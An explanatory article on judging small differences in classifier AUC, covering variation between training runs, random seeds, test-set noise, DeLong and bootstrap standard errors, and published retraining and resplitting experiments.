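# Judging small AUC differences with repeated model fits and two-sample t-tests

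## AUC, model fits and what is being compared

A binary classifier is a program that scores how likely each case is to belong to one of two classes, such as diseased or healthy. Researchers commonly summarize its quality with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). Suppose training procedure A produces a classifier with an AUC of 0.845 on a set of test cases, procedure B produces one with 0.841, and someone has to decide whether to prefer A. Differences this small occur in real research. For example, *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) revisits a comparison of two training methods whose AUCs were within 0.006 of each other after two training runs per method.

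The decision is hard because training usually involves chance. A second run of procedure A, with only the random numbers changed, might give 0.839. Whether a lead of 0.004 is meaningful depends on how much AUC varies between runs and on what the person deciding wants to know.

### What AUC measures

AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of positive cases that the classifier catches against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, for every cut-off on the score. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

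This reading also gives a way to compute AUC by hand. Pair every positive case with every negative case, give the pair 1 point if the positive has the higher score, half a point for a tie and 0 otherwise, and take the average. Suppose three positive cases have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negative cases have scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs:

| | Negative, 0.6 | Negative, 0.4 | Negative, 0.2 |
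|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The points add up to 7.5, and 7.5 ÷ 9 gives an AUC of 0.833. Hanley and McNeil did the same calculation for a radiologist's ratings of CT images from 58 normal and 51 abnormal patients. The points for the 2,958 pairs add up to 2,642, so the AUC is 0.893.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score in the table would leave it at 0.833. Raising the top negative from 0.6 to 0.8 would put it above the positive at 0.7, which would lose one point and lower the AUC to 0.722. Each pair matters far less in a larger test set. With 500 positives and 500 negatives there are 250,000 pairs, so A's lead of 0.004 over B amounts to a net 1,000 pairs.

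### Training, validation and test data

Developers normally divide their data into three parts before training. The learning algorithm fits its adjustable numbers to the training set; in a neural network, these numbers are the weights on the connections between units. Developers use the validation set, also called the development or tuning set, to make choices that the algorithm does not make itself, such as how large the network should be or when to stop training. They set the test set aside until those choices are final, then use it to compute the score they report in the paper. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinctions. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, testing data are used for "an independent evaluation" of the system before it goes on the market.

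In *Individual predictions matter*, for example, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) retrained a network for detecting 14 findings in chest X-rays. They divided 112,120 images into 78,468 for training (70 per cent), 11,219 for tuning (10 per cent) and 22,433 for testing (20 per cent).

A developer who tries thirty settings and keeps the one with the best validation AUC has partly selected for luck on the validation cases, so the winning validation AUC will tend to be too high. The test AUC does not have this bias because the test cases were kept separate and played no part in the selection. But it is still an estimate from a finite sample of cases, and it describes the one model produced by one run.

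### What differs between two fits

A fit, or run, is one complete execution of a training procedure and produces one fitted model and one test AUC. Two fits of the same procedure can diverge at several points.

The first source of variation between fits is the data split. If the developer splits the data again for each fit, the training and test cases change each time. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, pointed out that adding or deleting a few training examples can change the resulting classifier a great deal, and that decision trees are known to have this problem.

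A neural network then needs starting values for its weights. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, describe the usual practice of drawing them at random from a bell curve centred on zero. People tend to think of this random initialisation first as a source of variation, but some procedures don't use it. Zech and colleagues started all 50 fits from the same weights, already trained on everyday photographs, so the fits differed only in the order of the training images.

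Data order matters because training proceeds in small batches, and each batch slightly changes the weights that the next one updates. Shuffling the cases differently therefore changes how the weights develop. Many procedures also include random operations. Data augmentation alters the training examples, for instance by randomly cropping or flipping images, and dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) lists all of these, from splits to dropout, as things a careful benchmark should let vary.

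The last source is rounding in computer arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, in double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for training, splits long sums into parts and computes them in parallel. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains that the total then depends on the order in which the partial sums are added.

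Differences this small matter because training magnifies them. Summers and Dinneen trained an image classifier twice, changing only one starting weight in the second fit, by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, one model classified 41.27% of the test images correctly and the other 30.85%. By the end of training their scores were similar, at 90.12% and 90.0%, but they were still different models. With a suitable training schedule, linear models reach the same best solution from any starting weights, so their AUC varies mainly with the data split.

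### What a seed does and does not fix

A computer generates random numbers with a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long, random-looking sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence, and in some set-ups, though not all, fixing the seed makes every fit identical. The experiments in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) used separate seeds for initialisation, data order and augmentation, and repeated runs with all three fixed produced the same network.

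A program often contains several random number generators, though, and a seed controls only the ones it is passed to. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), on a model that handles images and text, reports results over three seeds per setting. The seed set the initial weights and the dropout, but it was never passed to the code that shuffles the training data. All three fits therefore used the examples in the same order, and the published standard deviations exclude any variation from data order. A seed also doesn't determine the split unless the developer's code uses that seed to draw it.

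The seed does not control hardware arithmetic. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU, even with identical seeds (*Reproducibility*, 2018, last updated October 2025). One cause is cuDNN, a library of GPU routines, which may time several algorithms during a run and keep the fastest, which can differ from one run to the next. Users can switch such behaviour off, usually with some loss of speed, which Summers and Dinneen put at about 15% in their case.

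Experiments with everything else fixed support this. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), fits on a CPU matched exactly, but on a GPU the weights diverged within 100 training steps. *The FID Lottery* (2026) describes 24 retrainings of an image generator on several GPUs, with the same initial weights, data order and training noise. The final weights still typically differed by 5 to 6 per cent of their overall size. Exact repetition is possible on GPUs with the right settings. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), Coakley and Gundersen turned on the deterministic options and confirmed that different machines in their cluster gave identical results over a single pass through the data.

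If procedure A gives an AUC of 0.845 with seed 1 today and again tomorrow, a colleague can confirm the number, but the repeat doesn't show what seed 2 would have given. This matters because there is nothing special about seed 1.

### This model or this procedure

A buyer who asks whether A is better than B wants to know whether one particular fitted model beats another. A researcher who asks this usually wants to know whether one training procedure beats another on average, over all the fits each might produce.

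Dietterich illustrated the difference with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier once and ships it in the instrument. It needs the best classifier it can find, whether that came from a generally good algorithm or a lucky run. A company that sells an e-mail program with a junk filter has to choose an algorithm, because the filter relearns its rules from each user's own mail. The quality of any single filter the company trained in the office matters little. Similarly, a hospital buying a frozen model faces the buyer's question of which model is best. If it plans to retrain the model every year on new patients, it faces the researcher's question of which algorithm is best.

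Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, make the same distinction between a model, meaning one particular set of weights, and a learning approach, meaning the whole set-up that produces such models. They object to drawing conclusions about approaches from the scores of single models. For example, the organisers of a 2017 competition on judging sentence similarity called the winning entry "the best overall system". The scores showed only that one model had done best, and another team's approach might have come first with a different sequence of random numbers.

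The two questions can have opposite answers. Suppose procedure B averages 0.846 over many fits and procedure A averages 0.843, but a single fit of each gave 0.841 for B and 0.845 for A. If those single-fit scores hold up on further test cases, a buyer choosing between the two finished models should take A's. A researcher deciding which procedure to build on should still choose B. More test cases would help the buyer but do little for the researcher, who needs more fits.

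Models with similar AUCs can still rank a particular patient very differently, which a buyer can't see from AUC alone. Across the 50 fits by Zech and colleagues, AUC on the full test set was fairly stable, but one patient's X-ray ranked anywhere from the 48th to the 95th percentile for pneumonia risk.

Each procedure has an expected AUC, the average that an endless series of fits would approach. Knopov and Shvai define the quantity of interest as the difference between the two expected AUCs. Several independent fits of each procedure give an estimate of this difference. They also expose an assumption that single-run comparisons leave untested. As *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) explains, inferring from "A scored x and B scored y" that B is worse assumes that a second run of A would return x. The paper compares refitting with new seeds to measuring one object twice, to learn how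 precise the ruler is before comparing two objects with it.

### Mean, standard deviation and standard error

Suppose the researcher fits procedure A five times on the same split, with a new seed each time, and gets test AUCs of 0.837, 0.841, 0.843, 0.845 and 0.849. These include both the original 0.845 and 0.841, the score that made procedure B look worse.

The mean of the five is 0.843. The standard deviation describes how far single fits typically lie from the mean. The distances here are 0.006, 0.002, 0, 0.002 and 0.006. Squaring them, adding the squares, dividing by four (one less than the number of fits) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.0045. This estimates the between-fit standard deviation of procedure A, but it reflects only the sources of variation that the researcher allowed to vary. Five fits on a single split don't show how the results would differ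 on another split.

Five other seeds would have given a slightly different mean, perhaps 0.841 or 0.846. If the researcher repeated the exercise thousands of times, with five new fits each time, the means would form a distribution called the sampling distribution of the mean. Its standard deviation, called the standard error, is the typical distance between a five-fit mean and procedure A's expected AUC. The researcher can estimate it from the original five fits by dividing their standard deviation by the square root of their number, which gives 0.0045/√5, or about 0.002. The tutorial *Confidence intervals* stresses that this kind of reasoning assumes a random sample and no source of error except chance. It therefore fails if the five fits are the best five out of twenty.

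Increasing the number of fits from five to 20 should leave the standard deviation near 0.0045, because individual fits would vary as much as before. The standard error would halve to about 0.001, because the mean would be taken over four times as many fits.

Papers often report a mean followed by "±" and a second number without saying what that number measures. The same five fits can be correctly summarized as 0.843 ± 0.0045, using the standard deviation, or 0.843 ± 0.002, using the standard error, and the second looks more than twice as precise. Gabbrielli, Valkama and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for selecting variability measure in limited-size ANOVA experiments*, cite a survey of *Nature Methods* in which 45% of articles used the standard deviation for error bars and 49% used the standard error. Their simulations also show that a standard deviation calculated from very few measurements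 tends to be too small, especially with only two. A researcher who fits each procedure twice will therefore often think its AUC varies less than it does.

Five fits of procedure B would give another mean with its own standard error. The two-sample t-test compares the difference between the two means with the uncertainty in both.

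## Theory: why one split and one fit leave a small difference undecided

Procedure A's single fit scored 0.845 and procedure B's scored 0.841. Each score reflects the procedure's expected AUC plus chance variation from two sources, the particular fit and the selection of test cases. These sources have different remedies, so it helps to work out their sizes separately before combining them.

### Noise from the test cases

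Suppose a developer freezes one model and scores it on a second sample of patients. The AUC will change even though the model hasn't. Hanley and McNeil gave a formula for the standard error that results. For a model with a true AUC of θ, scored on P positive and N negative cases, it is:

SE = √{ [θ(1 − θ) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (P × N) }

Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen positives both score above one randomly chosen negative. Q₂ is the probability that one randomly chosen positive scores above two randomly chosen negatives. If the scores follow a negative exponential distribution, both depend only on θ, with Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ).

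Take an AUC of 0.80 with 200 positives and 200 negatives. Then θ² is 0.64, Q₁ is 0.8/1.2 = 0.6667 and Q₂ is 1.28/1.8 = 0.7111. The three terms in the square brackets are:

- θ(1 − θ) = 0.16
- 199 × (0.6667 − 0.64) = 5.31
- 199 × (0.7111 − 0.64) = 14.15

They add up to 19.62. Dividing by the 40,000 pairs and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.022, more than five times A's lead of 0.004.

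The 40,000 pairs overlap because each case appears in many of them. One positive case with an unusually low score can rank below many negatives at once, and the second and third terms account for this dependence. If the pairs were independent, only the first term would count, and the standard error would be √(0.16/40,000) = 0.002, much smaller than the value above.

Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many cases, so 800 of each class would reduce it to about 0.011. Adding cases of only one class helps less. With 200 positives and 2,000 negatives, the standard error is still 0.019, and no number of further negatives would lower it much because the sample would have only 200 positives.

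The formula uses the exponential distribution for convenience, and Hanley and McNeil found that other plausible distributions changed the standard error little. Knopov and Shvai checked the formula against scores drawn from bell curves. The variances agreed to within about 2% for AUCs up to 0.75. At 0.90 the formula's variance was 13% too high, which makes it conservative.

When two frozen models are scored on separate samples of this size, the difference between their AUCs includes the noise in both, so its standard error is 0.022 × √2, or about 0.031. By Hanley and McNeil's companion formula for sample sizes, a one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold would need about 61,000 positives and 61,000 negatives for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.004, between AUCs of 0.841 and 0.845.

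### Two models scored on the same cases

Researchers can do much better than that by scoring both models on the same patients, as they nearly always do. A test set with many hard cases then lowers both AUCs, so much of the noise cancels out of the difference. Hanley and McNeil warned that their sample sizes do not suit this paired design. A follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), gave a table for converting the correlation between two sets of ratings into a correlation between the two AUCs. If that correlation is 0.9 and each AUC has a standard error of 0.022, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.031 to about 0.010.

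The table assumed bell-shaped score distributions. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, removed that assumption by estimating the variances and the correlation directly from the ranks.

The method gives every case a placement value. For a positive case, this is the share of negatives that score below it, with ties counting half. In the nine-pair example of the previous section, the three positives have placement values of 1, 1 and 0.5, which average 0.833, the AUC. A negative's placement value is the share of positives that score above it, again with ties counting half, so the three negatives have values of 0.67, 0.83 and 1. The spread of these values within each class shows how much the AUC depends on which cases were sampled. With only six cases, the standard error is 0.19. For two models,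 the method also measures how closely their placement values rise and fall together across cases. The more closely they do, the more noise cancels in the difference between the AUCs.

This answers the buyer's question well, since that question is about two finished models. But the calculation treats both models as fixed, so it gives no information about how a second fit of either procedure would have scored.

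### Adding the luck of the fit

Knopov and Shvai add the missing part with a two-level model. The measured AUC of one fit is a sum of three terms:

measured AUC = μ + a + e

Here μ is the procedure's expected AUC. The fit effect a is the difference between this fit's true AUC and μ, and its variance across fits is σ². The test-item noise e is the error from scoring the fit on a finite sample of cases, and its variance is v. Both a and e average zero. Radiologists have long used a similar structure in studies where several readers interpret several cases, with readers in place of fits.

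Suppose first that every fit is scored on its own fresh test sample. The variance of the difference between two means then follows in three steps:

1. The fit effect and the test-item noise are uncorrelated, so their variances add. One measured AUC has variance σ² + v.
2. Averaging n independent fits divides the variance by n, giving (σ² + v)/n.
3. The two procedures' means are independent, so the variance of their difference is the sum of the two: (σ²_A + v_A)/n + (σ²_B + v_B)/n.

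If the procedures are equally variable, the variance of the difference is 2(σ² + v)/n, and its square root is the standard error. The table below gives that standard error for an AUC of 0.80 and a fit effect with a standard deviation of 0.0045, the value from procedure A's five fits in the previous section.

| Test cases per class, for each fit | 1 fit per procedure | 5 fits per procedure | 20 fits per procedure |
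|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 20,000 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Unlimited | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Down each column, the number of test cases increases, which reduces v but doesn't change σ². With one fit per model, even an unlimited test set leaves a standard error of 0.006, which is larger than A's lead. Across each row, the number of fits increases, which reduces the contributions of both v and σ² to the standard error, because each new fit comes with new test cases.

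This design also simplifies the analysis, because the sample variance of the n scores estimates σ² + v. A t-test on the scores therefore accounts for the test-item noise without estimating the two parts separately.

### When all fits share one test set

Researchers rarely have a fresh test sample for each fit. They make one split and score every fit of both procedures on the same test cases. The test-item noise is then not independent across fits, so dividing all of it by n is wrong.

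The noise in a measured AUC has three parts. Every fit of both procedures shares the first, which arises because the test set is a little easier or harder than average. All fits of one procedure share the second, which arises because the test set happens to suit A or B. Statisticians call this second part an interaction between procedure and test set. The third part is specific to the individual fit.

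Only the last piece shrinks as fits accumulate. The common difficulty cancels when the means are subtracted because it shifts both equally, but the interaction remains. Suppose that over the whole patient population A's expected AUC is 0.843 and B's is 0.846. The test set is slightly easy, which adds 0.005 to both. It also contains unusually many scans from one type of machine, which adds 0.003 to A and takes 0.003 from B. The fits of A will then average about 0.851 and those of B about 0.848. A thousand fits of each would measure A's 0.003 lead on this test set very precisely, although B is better by 0.003 on patients in general.

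Nothing in the scores would warn the researcher. A shift that moves all of A's fits together leaves their standard deviation unchanged.

There are therefore two differences someone might want to know. One is the average difference on this test set. Knopov and Shvai show that, provided the test cases played no part in producing the fits, repeated fits estimate this difference properly and the variance among the fits is the right one to use. They consider this the difference most benchmark comparisons are meant to measure. The other is the difference on new cases from the same population, which matters to a hospital that will use the procedure on next year's patients.

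*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) makes the same distinction in a study of AI agents that act in small grid worlds, where maps take the place of patients. Its model has separate variances for the training seed, the map, the combination of seed and map, and the randomness of a single evaluation. When all runs share a fixed set of maps, the map term cancels in a comparison and matters only for claims about new maps.

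The spread across fits can be much smaller than the noise from the test cases. Knopov and Shvai examined 25 fits of a language model that classified 872 sentences as positive or negative in tone. All 25 fits classified the same 82% of sentences correctly, so their accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.005. Drawing a new set of sentences would have changed each accuracy by about 0.009. The chest X-ray fits of Zech and colleagues followed the same pattern on their smaller test set, where the 95% DeLong interval for the pneumonia AUC was more than twice as wide as the range covering most of the 50 refits. Judging by the agreement between fits alone would have made the AUC for new patients seem far more certain than it was.

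The standard error should include the test-item variance when the aim is to estimate the AUC difference on new cases, because it is too small otherwise. If the aim is to estimate the difference on this test set, the cases are fixed, and adding that variance makes the standard error too large.

A single split also fixes the training cases. *Assessment of Multiple-Biomarker Classifiers* (2019) found that the finite training sample contributed more variance than the finite test sample when competing classifiers were compared. This contradicts an older view in pattern recognition, which the paper traces to a textbook by Fukunaga, that the test sample dominates the variance of a performance estimate. The finding is consistent with the cancellation described above, because shared test cases remove much of the test noise from a difference, while two procedures may respond quite differently to the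 same training cases.

*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) compares 20 fits on one split with 20 fits on redrawn splits, using the same amount of computation for each. Repeating the fit on a fixed split averages out only the variance specific to each fit, and the size of that variance depends on the algorithm. Redrawing the split also reduces the evaluation noise that all the algorithms share. However, the redrawn training sets overlap, so the resulting scores are not independent.

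### Bringing the test cases back in

For the difference on new cases, a researcher with one test set can estimate the missing variance by bootstrapping, which means treating the test set as a stand-in for the population and drawing new samples from it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the existing one, with replacement, so that some cases appear twice or more and others not at all.
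2. Recompute the AUC of every fit on the new set, average over the fits of each procedure, and take the difference between the two averages.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and calculate the variance of the differences.

Using the same redrawn cases for both procedures preserves the cancellation of common difficulty. The variance from step 3 then goes into the standard error alongside the variance between fits:

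SE² = V_boot + s²_A/n + s²_B/n

where s_A and s_B are the between-fit standard deviations.

Cascone, Cascone and colleagues (2026), in *When Stillness Looks Fake*, used this formula with three fits per procedure to study a detector of faked videos that tends to give real people higher "fake" scores when they are silent. They measured this bias with an AUC, the probability that a silent clip scores higher than a speaking clip of the same person, expressed as a percentage. Training the detector on one type of fake gave 78.3, and training it on another gave 51.6. The difference of 26.7 points had a 95% interval of 21.6 to 31.8, which reflects both the choice of people in the test data and the variation between fits.

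Two details of their method are useful elsewhere. First, they resampled connected groups of people and recording sessions instead of individual clips, because clips of one person resemble each other and are not separate evidence. The same applies to a medical test set with several scans per patient. Second, they widened the interval because three fits give only a rough estimate of the spread between fits. Their formula for the degrees of freedom, which determine how much to widen the interval, treats the two between-fit variances as uncertain and the bootstrap variance as known. When the bootstrap variance is a larger share of the total, there are more degrees of freedom and the interval needs less widening.

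In the running example, suppose the AUCs from five fits of each procedure have a standard deviation of 0.0045, and bootstrapping the test cases gives the difference a standard error of 0.006. Variation between fits contributes a standard error of 0.0028, so the combined standard error is √(0.0028² + 0.006²), or 0.0066. Going from five fits to 20 would halve the between-fit part but reduce the total only to 0.0062, so this researcher should spend the remaining budget on test cases.

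The sum is slightly too large because the noise specific to one fit on one case enters both parts. An alternative is to redraw fits and cases together in each round of the bootstrap. Knopov and Shvai tested this on simulated data and found that the intervals can be too wide or too narrow. When fits varied little, nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference 98 to 100% of the time. With two fits per procedure and a between-fit standard deviation of 0.01, they contained it only 84% of the time, and five to eight fits were needed to bring coverage close to 95%. Redrawing from two values understates the variance of their mean by half. The formula above avoids that error because it uses the ordinary standard deviation, which divides by n − 1.

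Neither method can correct for a test set from the wrong population. If all the cases come from one hospital, redrawing them shows how the result might differ for other patients of that hospital. Only test data from other hospitals can show whether A's lead would hold there.

### Why a single fit is not enough

All of these calculations need the between-fit standard deviation, which can't be estimated from one fit per procedure. With a single fit, the mean is the score itself, so the formula divides a squared deviation of zero by n − 1, which is also zero. The result is therefore undefined and shouldn't be read as a lack of variation between fits.

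The observed lead of 0.004 is the sum of the difference between the two expected AUCs, the difference between the two fit effects, and the test-item noise. The DeLong method can estimate the size of the noise, but we cannot separate the other two parts using a single observed lead. A's expected AUC might be 0.004 higher with equally lucky fits, or 0.003 lower with a fit that was luckier by 0.007. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) points out that the variance between runs determines how far a single-seed result can lie from the average over many runs. We cannot estimate that variance from a single result.

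Intervals based only on the test cases are risky because they still look reasonable. Knopov and Shvai simulated two procedures with no true difference and calculated such intervals from 2,000 test cases of each class. With a between-fit standard deviation of 0.01, the nominal 95% intervals contained zero only about 53% of the time. The intervals were no wider when fits varied more, because the calculation treated the fits as fixed.

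A researcher who can run only one fit could borrow a standard deviation from earlier work on a similar procedure. This is better than assuming zero, but the borrowed value may not apply to the new experiment. Knopov and Shvai found that for one training recipe, the standard deviation of accuracy ranged from 0.002 to 0.061 across three language tasks. Estimating the standard deviation from the experiment itself requires at least two fits of each procedure. If A's two fits score 0.845 and 0.839, its estimated standard deviation is 0.0042, although an estimate from two scores is very rough.

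## Retraining experiments: how far AUC moves by chance

To borrow a between-fit standard deviation, a researcher needs experiments in which someone ran one training procedure many times and changed only the random parts. The results can be hard to compare because some groups report the standard deviation and others report the range from lowest to highest score. The range grows with the number of fits. If scores follow a bell curve, it averages about 2.3 standard deviations for five fits, 4.5 for 50 and 5 for 100. A range of 0.02 across five fits therefore suggests about twice as much variation as the same range across 50.

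### Refitting on the same data

Zech and colleagues trained a chest X-ray model 50 times, changing only the order of the training images. For each of the 14 findings, they measured the gap between the second-lowest and second-highest AUC. On the full test set of 22,433 images, this gap ranged from 0.004 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) to 0.067 for hernia. It was 0.023 for pneumonia, and the median across findings was 0.012.

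Dividing such a width by 3.7 gives a rough standard deviation, about 0.003 for the median finding. The difference between two single fits has a standard deviation √2 times larger, or about 0.0046. With this much variation, single fits of two equally good procedures would differ in AUC by at least 0.004 more than a third of the time.

The hernia figure is so large because only 42 test images showed a hernia. Each accounts for more than 2% of the positive-negative pairs used to compute the AUC, and having 22,000 negatives doesn't reduce that share.

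The group then scored the same 50 models on 792 of the test images, to imitate the smaller sets that radiologists label by hand. The widths rose, ranging from 0.018 for effusion to 0.082 for hernia, with pneumonia at 0.054. The models hadn't changed, so the extra spread came from the choice of test images.

The 95% DeLong intervals for a single model on the 792 images were wider than these ranges for all 14 findings. Their average width was between 0.065 and 0.137, depending on the finding. Zech and colleagues concluded that researchers could use the standard tests to compare networks, provided they keep the variability in mind. This goes further than the evidence, because those intervals describe the AUC of one model, and the interval for the difference between two models on the same cases is much narrower. Variation between fits that is small compared with a single model's interval can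 still be large compared with the interval for a difference.

Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023) found in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis* that a paired test did produce too many false positives for this reason. They let more things vary, retraining three published cancer detectors on fixed training data with new initial weights, data order and random augmentation each time. They scored every fit on the same test cases.

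| Task | Fits | Test cases (with cancer) | Mean AUC | Standard deviation | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 7 | 300 (88) | 0.895 | 0.008 | 0.023 |
| Pancreatic cancer, CT | 7 | 361 (281) | 0.903 | 0.012 | 0.038 |
| Lung nodules, CT | 10 | 602 (62) | 0.913 | 0.005 | 0.017 |

Each fit here was an ensemble of five or 20 networks that pool their predictions, which should make the scores vary less. When Zech and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten networks, the standard deviation of a patient's predicted risk fell from 54% of its mean to 17%. Scores from single networks would probably have varied more than the table shows.

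The amount of variation also depends on the task. Bosma and colleagues used the same pancreas scans and nearly the same training method to train networks that outline the organ. Outlines are usually scored by their overlap with an expert's. This score differed by only 0.2 points between the best and worst fits, while the AUC for cancer detection differed by 3.8 points.

In two imaging papers from 2026, changing the random seed moved AUC by very different amounts. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a network for detecting the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Five seeds gave AUCs from 0.916 to 0.961, with a standard deviation of 0.019. The paper's main results come from the best of the five, although it recommends the mean as the summary of expected performance. *BrainFusionNet*, a brain tumour classifier, had AUCs from 0.9992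 to 0.9995 across five seeds.

The second result is a poor guide to a classifier with an AUC of 0.85, because the AUC of a network that misorders only about 6 in 10,000 pairs has almost no room to vary. The first result is only a rough guide, because five fits give an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a measured value of 0.019 is compatible with a true value from about 0.011 to 0.055.

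### Redrawing the split

Singh, Pencina and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of train/test sample regimen on performance estimate stability of machine learning*, redrew the train/test split 100 times for four standard algorithms. In their main dataset of 681 patients who had a heart scan, the algorithms predicted which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow. With 70% of the patients used for training and 30% for testing, AUC ranged from 0.726 to 0.853 for logistic regression and from 0.687 to 0.850 for naive Bayes, a simple probability model. Even the steadiest algorithm, random forest, had a range of 0.10. On a second dataset with 2,691 patients, the ranges shrank to between 0.07 and 0.09.

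The group also tried tenfold cross-validation, which divides the patients into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every patient has been tested once. Across 100 ways of dividing the 681 patients, the AUC of logistic regression ranged only from 0.783 to 0.802. When the group pooled ten rounds of cross-validation for each estimate, the AUC ranged from 0.791 to 0.797.

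Every round uses the same 681 patients, so the narrow range shows only that the way of dividing them hardly matters any more. Another 681 patients could still give a quite different AUC. The study's confidence intervals do not account for this. The 95% interval was 0.066 wide for one round of cross-validation and 0.021 wide for ten pooled rounds, smaller by a factor of √10, because the calculation treated ten predictions for each patient as if they came from 6,810 different patients.

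Clinical papers from 2026 report similar swings. *Classification of recurrence status after surgical treatment of chronic subdural hemorrhage* tests a model that predicts whether bleeding around the brain will return after surgery. Over 20 splits with the settings fixed, its AUC ranged from 0.640 to 0.804, with a standard deviation of 0.041. In *Comparison of Internal Validation Strategies for Estimating Machine Learning Model Performance*, a study of deaths from liver cancer, the researchers also repeated the tuning on each of six splits. Random forest's AUC ranged from 0.731 to 0.892, and the other two algorithms had larger standard deviations. The split the researchers had originally used happened to give all three algorithms AUCs near the top of their ranges.

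AUC varies more for rare classes. Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Fold*, studied programs that detect small facial muscle movements in video. They divided the people in the dataset into three groups, or folds, trained on two and tested on the third, and repeated this with four different divisions. Across the test folds, the standard deviation of AUC was between 0.005 and 0.017 for the five most common movements. For the rarest, which appeared in 3 to 6% of the frames, it was 0.035. The average standard deviation over all 12 movements was 0.017 with three folds and 0.026 with five, where each test fold contains fewer people. These figures are for single folds, so an average over three folds would vary less. F1, a score that depends on a fixed cut-off, varied about twice as much as AUC.

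A single split can also give a misleading result about which method is better. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) studied a system that detects defective products and learns from a human reviewer's corrections. They compared two ways of choosing which of its mistakes to review, either at random or starting with the scores closest to the cut-off. With a single seed, they had earlier found random choice better in 9 of 11 product categories. Over 20 splits, they found no significant difference in any of 15 categories, and individual splits could favour either method, so they retracted the earlier finding.

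Some test sets in that study were very small. The one for toothbrushes had about 13 images, and the measured effect of the corrections ranged from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.31, depending on the split. Roughly four normal images and nine defective ones make only 36 normal-defective pairs, so AUC changes by about 0.028 whenever one pair changes order. None of this variation came from training, because the network's weights stayed frozen.

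### Splits and seeds side by side

Researchers have to vary the split and the seed separately on the same task to find out which matters more. Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, did this for five algorithms. They kept one split and trained with 50 seeds, then kept one seed and trained on 50 splits. They tuned the settings once and then kept them fixed.

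Two of the four datasets use AUC, and the other two use squared error. One AUC task was to predict which of a million home loans would run into trouble; about 1% did. The other was to tell gamma rays from background noise in 19,020 simulated telescope recordings. Both test sets contained 20% of the data. The table gives the range of AUC (highest minus lowest).

| Algorithm | Telescope, 50 splits | Telescope, 50 seeds | Loans, 50 splits | Loans, 50 seeds |
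|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Neural network, no dropout or shuffling | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| Random forest | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| XGBoost | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.004 |

The split moved AUC more than the seed did in every row. For random forest on the loans, it moved AUC 16 times as much, probably because a forest averages many trees, which evens out their random differences. For the second neural network on the loans, the factor was only 1.4. That network had no dropout or shuffling, so only its initial weights were random, yet its loan scores varied more with the seed than the full network's did.

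Xavier Bouthillier and colleagues separated the sources of variation further in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. On five deep-learning tasks, they varied one source at a time, using 200 seeds for each. To vary the data, they drew a new training set with replacement each time and tested on the examples left out. This resampling caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as data order. The sources interact, so their separate variances do not add up to the total.

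These results mostly concern measures other than AUC. The group used accuracy for one photograph classification task and two text classification tasks. The other two tasks were marking objects in images and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule.

For the three accuracy tasks, they also checked whether the size of the test set could explain the effect of resampling. If a classifier has the same chance of being right on every case, its accuracy varies like the share of heads in a series of coin tosses. For test sets of 277, 872 and 10,000 cases, this gives standard deviations of about 2.8, 0.7 and 0.3 percentage points, which are close to the observed values.

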